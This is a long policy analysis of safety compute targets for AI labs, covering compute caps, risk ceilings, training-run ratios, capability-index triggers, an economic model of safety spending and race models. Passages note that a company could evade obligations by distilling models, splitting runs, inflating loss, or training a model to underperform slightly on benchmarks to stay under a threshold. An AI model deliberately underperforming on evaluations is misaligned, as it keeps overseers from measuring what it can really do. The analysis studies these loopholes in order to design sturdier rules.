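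The compute gap between individual companies is smaller than the gap between national totals. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Under a 15 percent cap, the American lab could use 0.53 units of compute for capability research for every unit its rival owned. A Chinese lab that used half its compute for research would use 0.5, and one that used 66 percent would use 0.66. The cap would therefore eliminate roughly all of the American lab's advantage in research compute, though the lab would keep its existing lead in knowledge and models. Pooling compute among US companies would restore the advantage, but they are competitors, and a Chinese government might find pooling easier to organize.

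The AI Futures Project says a cap would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that the time could be used to protect American labs against espionage, which could otherwise erase a lead overnight.

Lifland thinks the same rivalry means a domestic cap can only be a first step toward an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead. Amodei also wants international coordination but puts less weight on it, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how close researchers are to knowing how to align very capable systems. If researchers need one or two more years, the US lead might nearly cover it, but no domestic cap would be enough if they need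 ten.

### Who could impose a cap

According to the August proposal, the US government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, and estimated that a new one would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both could be right, because Congress might pass a law quickly in a crisis before there are auditors to enforce it.

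Until then, access depends on the companies. Another commenter noted that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and withdraw once an audit threatened to restrict its training. Bank examiners don't face this problem because the law gives them access. Dean and Larsen propose starting with a voluntary system so that companies can find its faults and lawmakers have something workable to adopt if they later decide to require it.

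### A ceiling on risk instead of a share of compute

The AI Futures Project calls compute shares imperfect proxies for risk, and the last of its August options would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month.

Even that example would allow a lot of risk. A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to 11 percent over a year. If the limit applied to each of five companies separately and all five reached it, the combined annual risk would be 45 percent, assuming the risks were independent.

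A risk ceiling rewards safety directly, because a lab that trains its models carefully could do more capability research than one that takes reckless shortcuts. A 20 percent cap allows both labs the same amount. Unlike a target set as a share of compute, a risk ceiling would also give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, because switching would lower each company's measured risk.

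The risk is hard to measure. Two competent assessors could give estimates for the same model that differ tenfold, and a company would naturally prefer the lower one. The group also warns that such a subjective rule would hold up less well under an incompetent or malicious government. In his December reply to Amodei, Lifland therefore favors compute caps, for now, over rules that block models when safety has not kept pace with capability.

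A middle course is to apply compute shares only once the danger passes a set level. IFP proposes identifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making automated research safer. This avoids the burden of a permanent cap if the danger never appears, but the government would have to recognize in time that a company had crossed a threshold. It would also need records of how the company used its compute beforehand to tell whether anything had moved.

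## Targets tied to a training run or to a capability level

IFP's thresholds could be based on the number of operations used to train a model, a measure the law already relies on to identify models for closer attention. They could also be based on a model's score on tests of ability. In November 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed using such a score to decide when AI companies must give safety a quarter of their compute.

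### Training thresholds in law

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known legal thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

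Under both rules, a developer has the same duties for a model that barely crosses the threshold as for one a hundred times larger. A ratio would require safety work in proportion to the training run, for example work worth a tenth of the compute used to train the model. No law or major company appears to have adopted such a rule. Heim and Koessler come closest to proposing one, writing that thresholds should make companies "invest appropriate resources in understanding these risks," but they don't give an amount. They also warn against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs, so their argument supports a ratio for testing more than a ratio for fixing the problems the tests find.

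Their reasons for measuring training compute also support a ratio. A company can estimate the size of a run before it starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning the company's methods. Costs rise with compute, so small developers would owe little. A ratio also gives each new model its own obligation. If the work must be finished before release, a company can't postpone it to the end of a four-year period, which the wording of OpenAI's 2023 pledge allowed.

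### A tenth of a run

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a post by Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, about the company's 2026 models. According to the post, most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run, and many used far fewer. The old US threshold would therefore not have covered most of them.

A tenth of a 10²⁶-operation training run is 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $12 million to $56 million at the chip prices and utilization rates in the earlier conversion example. Anthropic's safety research probably used around $430 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the company trained one 10²⁶-operation model each quarter, it would already be spending about 8 to 36 times the required amount. Even a one-to-one ratio would cost only $120 million to $560 million per model.

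A safety target set as a fraction of a final training run's compute is small mainly because final runs use a minority of research compute. Efficiency gains shrink the target further. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, as in the estimate Barnett cites, a developer that trains an equally dangerous model next year will have to do only a third as much safety work.

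### Capability from outside the run

Using a ratio also means assuming that the size of a run is a good guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter examined that assumption in October 2025. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Since then, developers have added a lot of capability by methods other than pretraining.

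The clearest case is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning (rewards for good answers) to teach a model to work through problems. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training that used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. With that training and more computing time per answer, the model's score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. A safety obligation set as a ratio would have risen by less than a tenth.

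Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total and at most about 14 percent. That was sensible in 2024. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the growth of reasoning training at tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Starting from a tenth of pretraining compute, reasoning training would overtake it in four to seven months at those rates. A ratio today would have to count both, and it could still miss the following:

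| Source of capability | Example | What a ratio could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one | DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute | The teacher's run |
| Training data written by other models | Generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4 | The compute that produced the data (the EU Act includes it, but the US order did not) |
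| Reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning | OpenAI researchers gave one part of the credit for their 2025 Math Olympiad gold | Training and running the grader |
| Tools and software around the model | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | All of it, since it involves no further training |

If the duty applies only to models that a company releases, the company could easily get around it through distillation. It could train a large teacher model, keep it private and release a student that took 3 percent of the compute. It would then owe only 3 percent of what the teacher would have required. If the duty applies to every run but is based on the largest one, the company could split one run into three equal runs, each continuing from the last, and cut its obligation by two thirds.

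Adding up all the runs behind a model would stop the splitting. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe a much broader sum, covering every computation that contributed causally to a model's output. That sum would include the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. It would also need detailed records, like the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose, and a rule for teacher models with several students, whose runs would otherwise be counted several times. If the sum also includes the experiments that led to the model, the base is close to the lab's whole research compute, and the ratio becomes an ordinary percentage target.

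Epoch AI suggests that regulators could still use training compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, though not to predict exactly what those models can do. Companies decide in advance roughly how much compute to use, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the measure is comparable across developers. A ratio needs a considerably more accurate measure than a legal threshold, which only has to identify models for scrutiny.

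### Pretraining loss as a trigger

A rule could instead be based on measurements of the model. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits on AI development based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Labs would promise to stay below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet an agreed milestone. The proposal doesn't set an amount of safety work, but the same measurements could trigger a safety resource target.

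Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in December but pointed out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The later o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

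Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan thinks a company could very easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly but reason just as well. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development.

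Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A safety obligation triggered by loss would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, though less strongly.

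### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In the LessWrong proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) ties the target to the finished model's capability score. ptd wants AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points, and more as capabilities increase. If companies don't make this commitment, ptd wants governments to press them to do so. The post doesn't specify whether the 25% refers to research compute or all compute. Anthropic would have to roughly quadruple its safety share if it refers to research compute, or increase it about sixfold if it refers to all compute.

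The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) currently draws on 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI reports scores for 264 models. The calculation borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, so that they fit this formula as well as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

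A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. In an example from Epoch AI, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes an increase in capability of about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 points on WeirdML.

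The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to those two. A model scoring 205 would therefore be ahead of GPT-5 by 2.75 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the frontier was rising by about 15.5 points a year, up from about 8 before 2024, according to Tech Jack Solutions. That is consistent with the 16-point rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At this pace, models would reach 205 in early 2029. If the pace doubled again, they would reach it around the end of 2027.

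### The nuclear comparison

The figure of 25 percent comes from nuclear power. Citing two technical sources, ptd writes that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, and picks the midpoint. Spending a quarter on safety therefore has precedent in an industry where a failure can be catastrophic.

The nuclear comparison does not show that a quarter is the right amount for AI. A nuclear plant's safety share is mostly the price of equipment that regulators require, such as containment structures and backup cooling. If cheaper equipment did the same job, the share would fall and the plant would be just as safe. AI developers can't yet buy equipment that makes a very capable model safe, so much of the money would go toward trying to invent it. The amount they need depends on how hard that problem is, which can't be estimated from the cost of a reactor.

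The bases also differ, because capital cost is the price of building a plant, whereas compute is a continuing expense that a lab can redirect from week to week. The nearest AI equivalent of a containment structure is probably monitoring models while they run. OpenAI reported a 20 percent overhead for its monitoring, which is within the nuclear range.

### Why 205

To set the threshold, ptd compares the worst disasters in the two industries. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion. It calls a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion, and gives the strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 169. It then assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Those inputs lead to a formula for the score at which an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl:

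169 + 5 × log₂(700 / damage from the hack in billions of dollars)

The threshold is 203 if the hack cost $6 billion and 208 if it cost $3 billion, so 205 is a fair round number. An error of a factor of two in either damage figure moves it by only 5 points, or about four months of progress.

The assumed doubling rate affects the threshold far more. The threshold is 241 if danger doubles every 10 points and 187 if it doubles every 2.5 points. At the recent pace, 187 is little more than a year away.

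The evidence for 5 points is weak. Epoch AI observed that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Both measure ability, and ptd acknowledges that the relationship "used to" hold and that equating it with danger is "heavily simplified and inaccurate." A model that can complete tasks twice as long won't necessarily steal twice as much money, because the damage from a hack also depends on how much the victim holds and how good its defenses are, and defenders can use the same models.

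The general index isn't designed to measure hacking ability either. Epoch AI publishes a separate Cyber ECI that draws on many security benchmarks the general index leaves out. A threshold justified by a hack would make more sense on that scale. General scores can also overstate what models can do in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

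Taken literally, the doubling assumption also undermines the 25 percent figure. If safety's share had to double whenever danger did, it would reach 50 percent at 210 points and 100 percent at 215. A percentage can't keep up with danger that doubles every few months, so the assumption is a better argument for slowing development than for a bigger safety budget.

The proposal's more modest arguments are stronger. Danger very probably increases with capability, so an obligation that rises with capability makes more sense than a flat one. Companies may also be more willing to accept a cost that starts later. ptd calls the demand "obviously, not enough" and mainly hopes it would set a precedent that helps with stricter rules.

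### Who controls the number

Under a ratio, the lab itself sets the number, although its cloud provider's records can at least confirm the total.

One advantage of ECI scores is that an outside organization, Epoch AI, produces them. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, but it also uses results that developers report. Its main worry now is that developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. If a score of 205 triggered an expensive obligation, a company would have a reason to stop at 204. It could train a model to do slightly worse on the relevant tests, or leave its best settings out of the public version.

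Epoch AI also can't score a model that it can't test. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. A lab could use such a model for its own research for months before it got a public score. Companies can calculate similar scores themselves. Anthropic has published an "Anthropic ECI" for some models, which uses the same method but adds internal benchmarks (described in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*). If a rule relied on such scores for unreleased models, an auditor would need access to the benchmarks and the results.

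The effect of the obligation also depends on whose score triggers it. If each company's own best model counts, a lab at 205 would have to move a large part of its compute to safety, while a rival at 203, less than seven weeks behind at the recent pace, would not. If the best model from any company counts, the leader isn't put at a disadvantage, but weaker developers have to move compute to safety because of a danger they didn't create.

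### Whether the obligation arrives before the risk

A company can set aside chips for safety before training begins because it knows roughly how large the run will be, but it can't score the model's capabilities until the model exists.

Companies already have some experience with capability triggers. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, discusses frontier safety policies, in which developers name dangerous capabilities and the security or safety measures they must take when a model has them. These policies trigger measures rather than spending, which affects timing because a company can install known safeguards while it holds back a release, but research may take years to produce anything useful.

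The proposal leaves safety teams very little time to use the extra compute. ptd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that an AI scoring 210 would outperform top human experts across the board. At 15.5 points a year, models would go from 205 to 210 in about four months. A safety team that received four times as much compute at 205 would barely have finished its first large experiments by then.

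The word "by" in the title suggests that companies should reach 25 percent before their models reach 205, and a schedule could make this explicit. For example, a lab that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute at 166 points could add half a percentage point for every point on the index, which would bring it to 15.5 percent at 185. A gradual increase would also give a company much less reason to hold its score just below 205.

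### Revision and saturation

The meaning of 205 points can change over time, whereas a threshold of 10²⁵ operations stays fixed, even though developers can do more with those operations each year. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift an old model's score, and it says it may revisit the two anchors. The 169 points that ptd gives for GPT-6 Astra are already 3 more than Lee's figure, which would be a 50 percent difference in danger at 5 points per doubling.

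Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the ECI. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But the formula can never produce a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch AI enters perfect results as 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, showed that this choice affects the index. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9 percent implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99 percent implies 22 points. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect on the final estimate, but the choice between 99 and 99.9 percent could still decide whether a company owes billions of dollars of compute.

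Choices like this will matter more as fewer tests remain difficult for models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof" because it links old benchmarks to newer, harder ones, but this works only as long as someone keeps producing harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. Both are among the index's 59 benchmarks.

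Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent. For a model with an ECI of 205 to score in that range, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI would need a difficulty between about 195 and 215, and one as shallow as WeirdML would need a difficulty between about 178 and 232. If fewer than four suitable benchmarks existed when the model arrived, it would get no ECI score, and an obligation set at 205 would never begin.

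A contract or law could guard against most of these problems. It could name one version of the method and define the 205 threshold as a lead over GPT-5 that is 2.75 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that rescaling the index around new anchors wouldn't move it. It could set a date on which the obligation begins even if no model has reached the threshold. And it could treat any model too capable for Epoch AI to score as having passed the threshold.

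## An economic model of how much compute safety should get, and from whom

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that connects the compute a lab gives to safety with the probability of catastrophe. Neither ptd's 25 percent nor the researchers' one-third was based on a calculation of how much safety work reduces risk. In the model's main scenario, taking extra safety compute from customers and using most of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent and most of the other inputs are assumptions, so the model is better for comparing forms of target than for predicting risk.

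### How the model works

The model follows one lab through a "takeoff period." The period begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab's compute, K, grows exponentially with time, t:

K(t) = e^(Gt)

Gan sets the growth rate, G, so that compute doubles every six months. The lab divides it into a share x for capability research, a share s for safety research and a share i for customers, and the three add up to one. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at this speed:

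speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab's best model has capability F. Gan assumes this productivity rises tenfold over the period, because better models help to build their successors. The exponent ε measures how strongly the speed of progress responds to compute. If ε were 1, half the compute would mean half the speed. Gan uses 1/2, which makes speed proportional to the square root of compute. Halving the research share then reduces speed to √0.5, or about 71 percent, of its previous level. To halve its speed, a lab would have to cut its research compute to a quarter.

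In the reference case, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and takes 18 months to reach the endpoint. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three. If the lab cut research to 25 percent of its compute, it would finish after 22.1 months. That is sooner than the 25.5 months implied by progress at 71 percent of the original speed, because a delayed lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

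In Gan's economic model, the risk is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Half of it comes from operating AI models and adds up month by month. The other half comes from training stronger ones and depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from every later AI model. With 5 percent of compute, a year of this research cuts all later risk by 64 percent. Gan assumes half of this learning would happen with no dedicated compute, for example by studying AI models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

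### Where the 75 percent comes from

Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also supplies the 18 months. The same example puts the risk at 40 percent if outside assessors hold companies to a limit. Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and works backward to how productive safety research must be for a pause to help that much. The resulting productivity figure makes safety research quite powerful in the model, but no experiment supports it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper by Gan, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe.

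Gan also runs the model with a starting risk of 25 percent, which matches a forecasting group's estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. The same plan cuts that risk to 14 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, and the plan would cut a 10 percent risk to about 5 percent. Changing the starting risk scales the benefit of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change the advice about where the compute should come from.

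### Taking compute from customers or from research

The regulator in the model wants the lowest possible risk but limits what customers give up. In the main scenario, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

The model shows how much a given sacrifice can reduce risk, but it does not determine how much compute safety should get, because the 11.5 percent is a policy choice. If all the extra compute comes from customers at a constant rate, giving up 11.5 percent of their services raises safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent and lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. By the same equations, a constant 25 percent share for safety would take away about a quarter of customers' services and leave a risk of about 46 percent.

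Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but also keeps customers waiting for better models. The cost of that delay depends on whether customers can use the research chips at the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs them for capability research. If customers can use all of them, their share of compute jumps to 95 percent, so every month of delay is expensive. If they can use none, because the machines are unsuitable or demand is too low, their share stays at 45 percent and delay costs much less.

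The table converts Gan's results into the effect of one more percentage point of compute for safety, starting from 14.8 percent.

| Source of the extra point | Delay at the endpoint | Services lost | Fall in risk | Fall in risk per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | None | 1.3% | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 3 days | 2.1% | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
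| Research, if customers can use none of them | 3 days | 1.2% | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

Taking compute for safety from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers if customers would end up with less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the takeoff period. The reverse is true above 63.5 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of a lab's compute, losing a percentage point slows it so little that safety's compute should come from research, whatever happens to the freed chips. Anthropic may be above that level, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, depending on how much of that is research. Safety's compute should also come from research in every case if ε is below 0.31, and from customers in every case if ε is above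 0.85.

How the value of compute to customers grows with the amount they get matters even more. Gan assumes that it grows with the square root of the amount, so twice the compute is worth 41 percent more. If it grows with the fourth root instead, the threshold rises to 240 percent. The customer share can't exceed 100 percent, so safety's compute should then always come from research. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI responds to its price suggest that the value levels off quickly.

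When safety takes more compute, a larger share should also come from capability research, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services, taking chips from research does less harm, even if customers could later use every freed chip. This gives some support for capping capability research alongside a large safety minimum, since a minimum alone lets the lab decide whether the compute comes from research or from customers.

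### Why the safety compute should come early

The timing of safety work has a large effect in the model. Giving safety a constant 14.8 percent of the lab's compute leaves a risk of 58 percent. The risk falls to 52 percent if the lab instead gives safety 26 percent until it is three-tenths of the way up the capability scale, which takes about 12 months, and then returns to 5 percent. Customers lose the same value of services under both schedules, but the second uses about 5 percent less compute for safety in total. A schedule with twelve steps instead of two starts safety at more than a third of the lab's compute, reduces it to 5 percent by about month 15, and leaves a risk of 51 percent. Allowing cuts to research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

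Safety knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects against nearly all of the risk, three quarters of which arrives in the second half of the capability scale. Early safety research also takes less away from customers, because a given share of compute serves them better later, when the lab has more chips and better models. As long as nothing else restricts either share, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month. The main exception is if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, as Amodei thinks it has since 2023, but even a threefold improvement over the period would not reverse the result.

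Some growth economists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two models, by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies put more of their effort into safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot and they give up less of value by forgoing it. In Aschenbrenner's version, a larger economy also carries a larger risk each year. Gan gives a unit of services the same weight at every date and assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The first assumption seems reasonable over 18 months, but the second is more doubtful because it depends on whether very capable AI that is still under control can help keep its successors safe.

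### Committing to a constant share

A percentage written into a law or contract will probably stay the same for years, and whoever writes it will not know how well safety research works. Gan tests how much is lost to that ignorance across 13 versions of the model. In some, safety research is much less productive, or its findings lose value as models become stronger. In others, the danger continues after the takeoff period, or safety work also advances capability.

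If customers can later use all the freed chips, the best constant rule under this uncertainty keeps research at 50 percent and gives safety 14.5 percent. In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, no other constant rule that Gan tried does better within the same limits. If customers can use none of the freed chips, the best rule for that case still comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice made with full knowledge.

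This means only that a regulator would choose nearly the same constant share with better information. The regulator still loses almost 7 points by keeping the share constant instead of starting high. The risk can also stay high even when the share is well chosen. If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the 14.5 percent rule cuts the risk only from 98 to 97 percent.

The result changes when safety work also advances capability. In these versions, a unit of safety compute contributes a fifth as much to capability as a unit of research compute. The constant rule then leaves risk up to 5.9 points higher than a better-informed choice would. Extra safety compute brings better models sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have asked for more. The regulator would avoid the whole 5.9-point loss by learning whether this overlap exists,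 but none of it by learning whether safety research is weak. Auditors therefore have a reason to study how much "safety" work improves models, as well as how many chip-hours it uses.

### A share or an amount

In Gan's model, the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. A lab that gives safety 5 percent of its compute learns as fast in the first month as in the eighteenth, when it has eight times as many chips in safety research. This would be realistic if experiments had to grow with the models they study. But the assumption partly builds in the conclusion that a target should be a percentage, because it makes a fixed number of chips less useful as the rest of the lab grows.

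One of Gan's 13 versions drops the assumption, so the part of safety learning that needs compute grows with the square root of the amount of compute. Gan did not test fixed amounts, but the model's equations can be solved for them. The table compares two constant shares with two fixed amounts, keeping research at 50 percent throughout. The smaller fixed amount is the compute the lab gives safety at the start, and the larger is eight times as much.

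| Safety compute during the takeoff period | Safety's share | Risk if the share matters | Risk if the amount matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of 5% | 5% throughout | 75% | 59% |
| Starting amount, never increased | 5%, falling to 0.6% | 83% | 75% |
| Constant share of 14.5% | 14.5% throughout | 58% | 35% |
| Eight times the starting amount, never increased | 40%, falling to 5% | 55% | 34% |

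The right-hand column is lower mainly because Gan did not readjust the other inputs, so the useful comparisons are between rows. If the share matters, freezing safety compute at its starting amount slows learning and raises the risk from 75 to 83 percent. If the amount matters, learning continues at its old speed under the freeze, but it would have sped up with a constant share. Under both assumptions, the risk is lower with a constant 5 percent share than with a frozen amount, by 8 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

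A large enough fixed amount does better than a constant share. If safety compute is fixed at eight times its starting amount, risk is slightly lower in both columns than with a constant 14.5 percent, and customers lose about 9 percent of their services instead of 11. This is because a fixed amount is a falling share, so more of the safety work happens early, which gives better results in the model. But it would mean giving safety 40 percent of compute on the first day, which no lab is likely to do. The advantage also depends on the danger ending after 18 months, because the share would otherwise keep halving every six months. The model therefore does not support the fixed targets that companies have adopted, which were small from the start or had no early deadline.

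If the amount matters, the case for starting early is weaker but remains. Growing compute then makes later safety research more productive too, which offsets one reason for doing it early. But knowledge gained early still protects against more of the risk, and customers still get more from each chip as models improve.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make a third assumption, that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the two competing companies in their model spend. If that were true, neither a percentage target nor a fixed-sum target would help, and only slower capability research would. As more of the learning happens without dedicated compute, Gan's model moves toward the same conclusion. If nine tenths of it does, rather than half, extra safety compute should always come from capability research.

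### What evidence could decide

A useful test would be to estimate how much compute researchers needed for each important safety advance, as Barnett did for training methods. If that requirement has grown about as fast as the labs' total compute, a percentage of compute is a better guide. If it has stayed flat, a fixed amount may be enough. The estimates would have to include compute used in failed experiments.

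Researchers could also check whether fixes they develop on small models still work on much larger ones. If so, safety teams can keep using cheap experiments rather than redeveloping the fixes at greater cost with each generation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows why this matters in a competitive market. In its model, cheaper compute makes AI less safe if the effort needed to make a system safe rises enough with its performance.

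Comparing labs would be more direct but harder. If two labs gave safety the same percentage of their compute and one had ten times as much compute, the larger lab should learn faster only if the absolute amount matters. Testing this would require measuring what each lab learned, and publications or test scores are not enough for that. Applying Gan's equations would require data on how much particular pieces of work reduced assessed risk, along with records of how each lab used its compute. The answer may well differ between monitoring and studies of small models.

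### When labs race each other

Gan's main model has a single lab, which obeys the regulator and has no rivals. A minimum for safety may achieve less when several labs compete, because they can respond to it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three labs racing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety, and the risk is again 75 percent.

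If a rule forces every lab to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, the labs in the model raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. They speed up because the added safety makes doing so less dangerous for them. The risk falls to 54 percent, but it would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent, so the faster race cancels more than a quarter of the benefit. Real labs would probably respond less strongly, because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race and so have no reason to keep serving them.

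*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to win the race, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. A company that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win.

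The number of companies also determines how growing budgets affect risk. More resources per company always bring advanced AI sooner. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can also make AI safer when there are few companies, because each can spend more on both safety and speed, but they make a catastrophe more likely once the number of companies passes the cutoff. A percentage minimum would therefore matter most in a crowded industry, where companies would otherwise put too much of their new money into speed.

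The two race models differ on what happens when one company holds back alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals ignore a small amount of restraint and slow down somewhat if one lab holds back a lot, but the industry gets only part of the benefit it would get from a rule that binds everyone. A voluntary pledge of compute looks more useful in the first model than in the second, and in both it can influence rivals only if they believe it.

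### Starting from what is at risk

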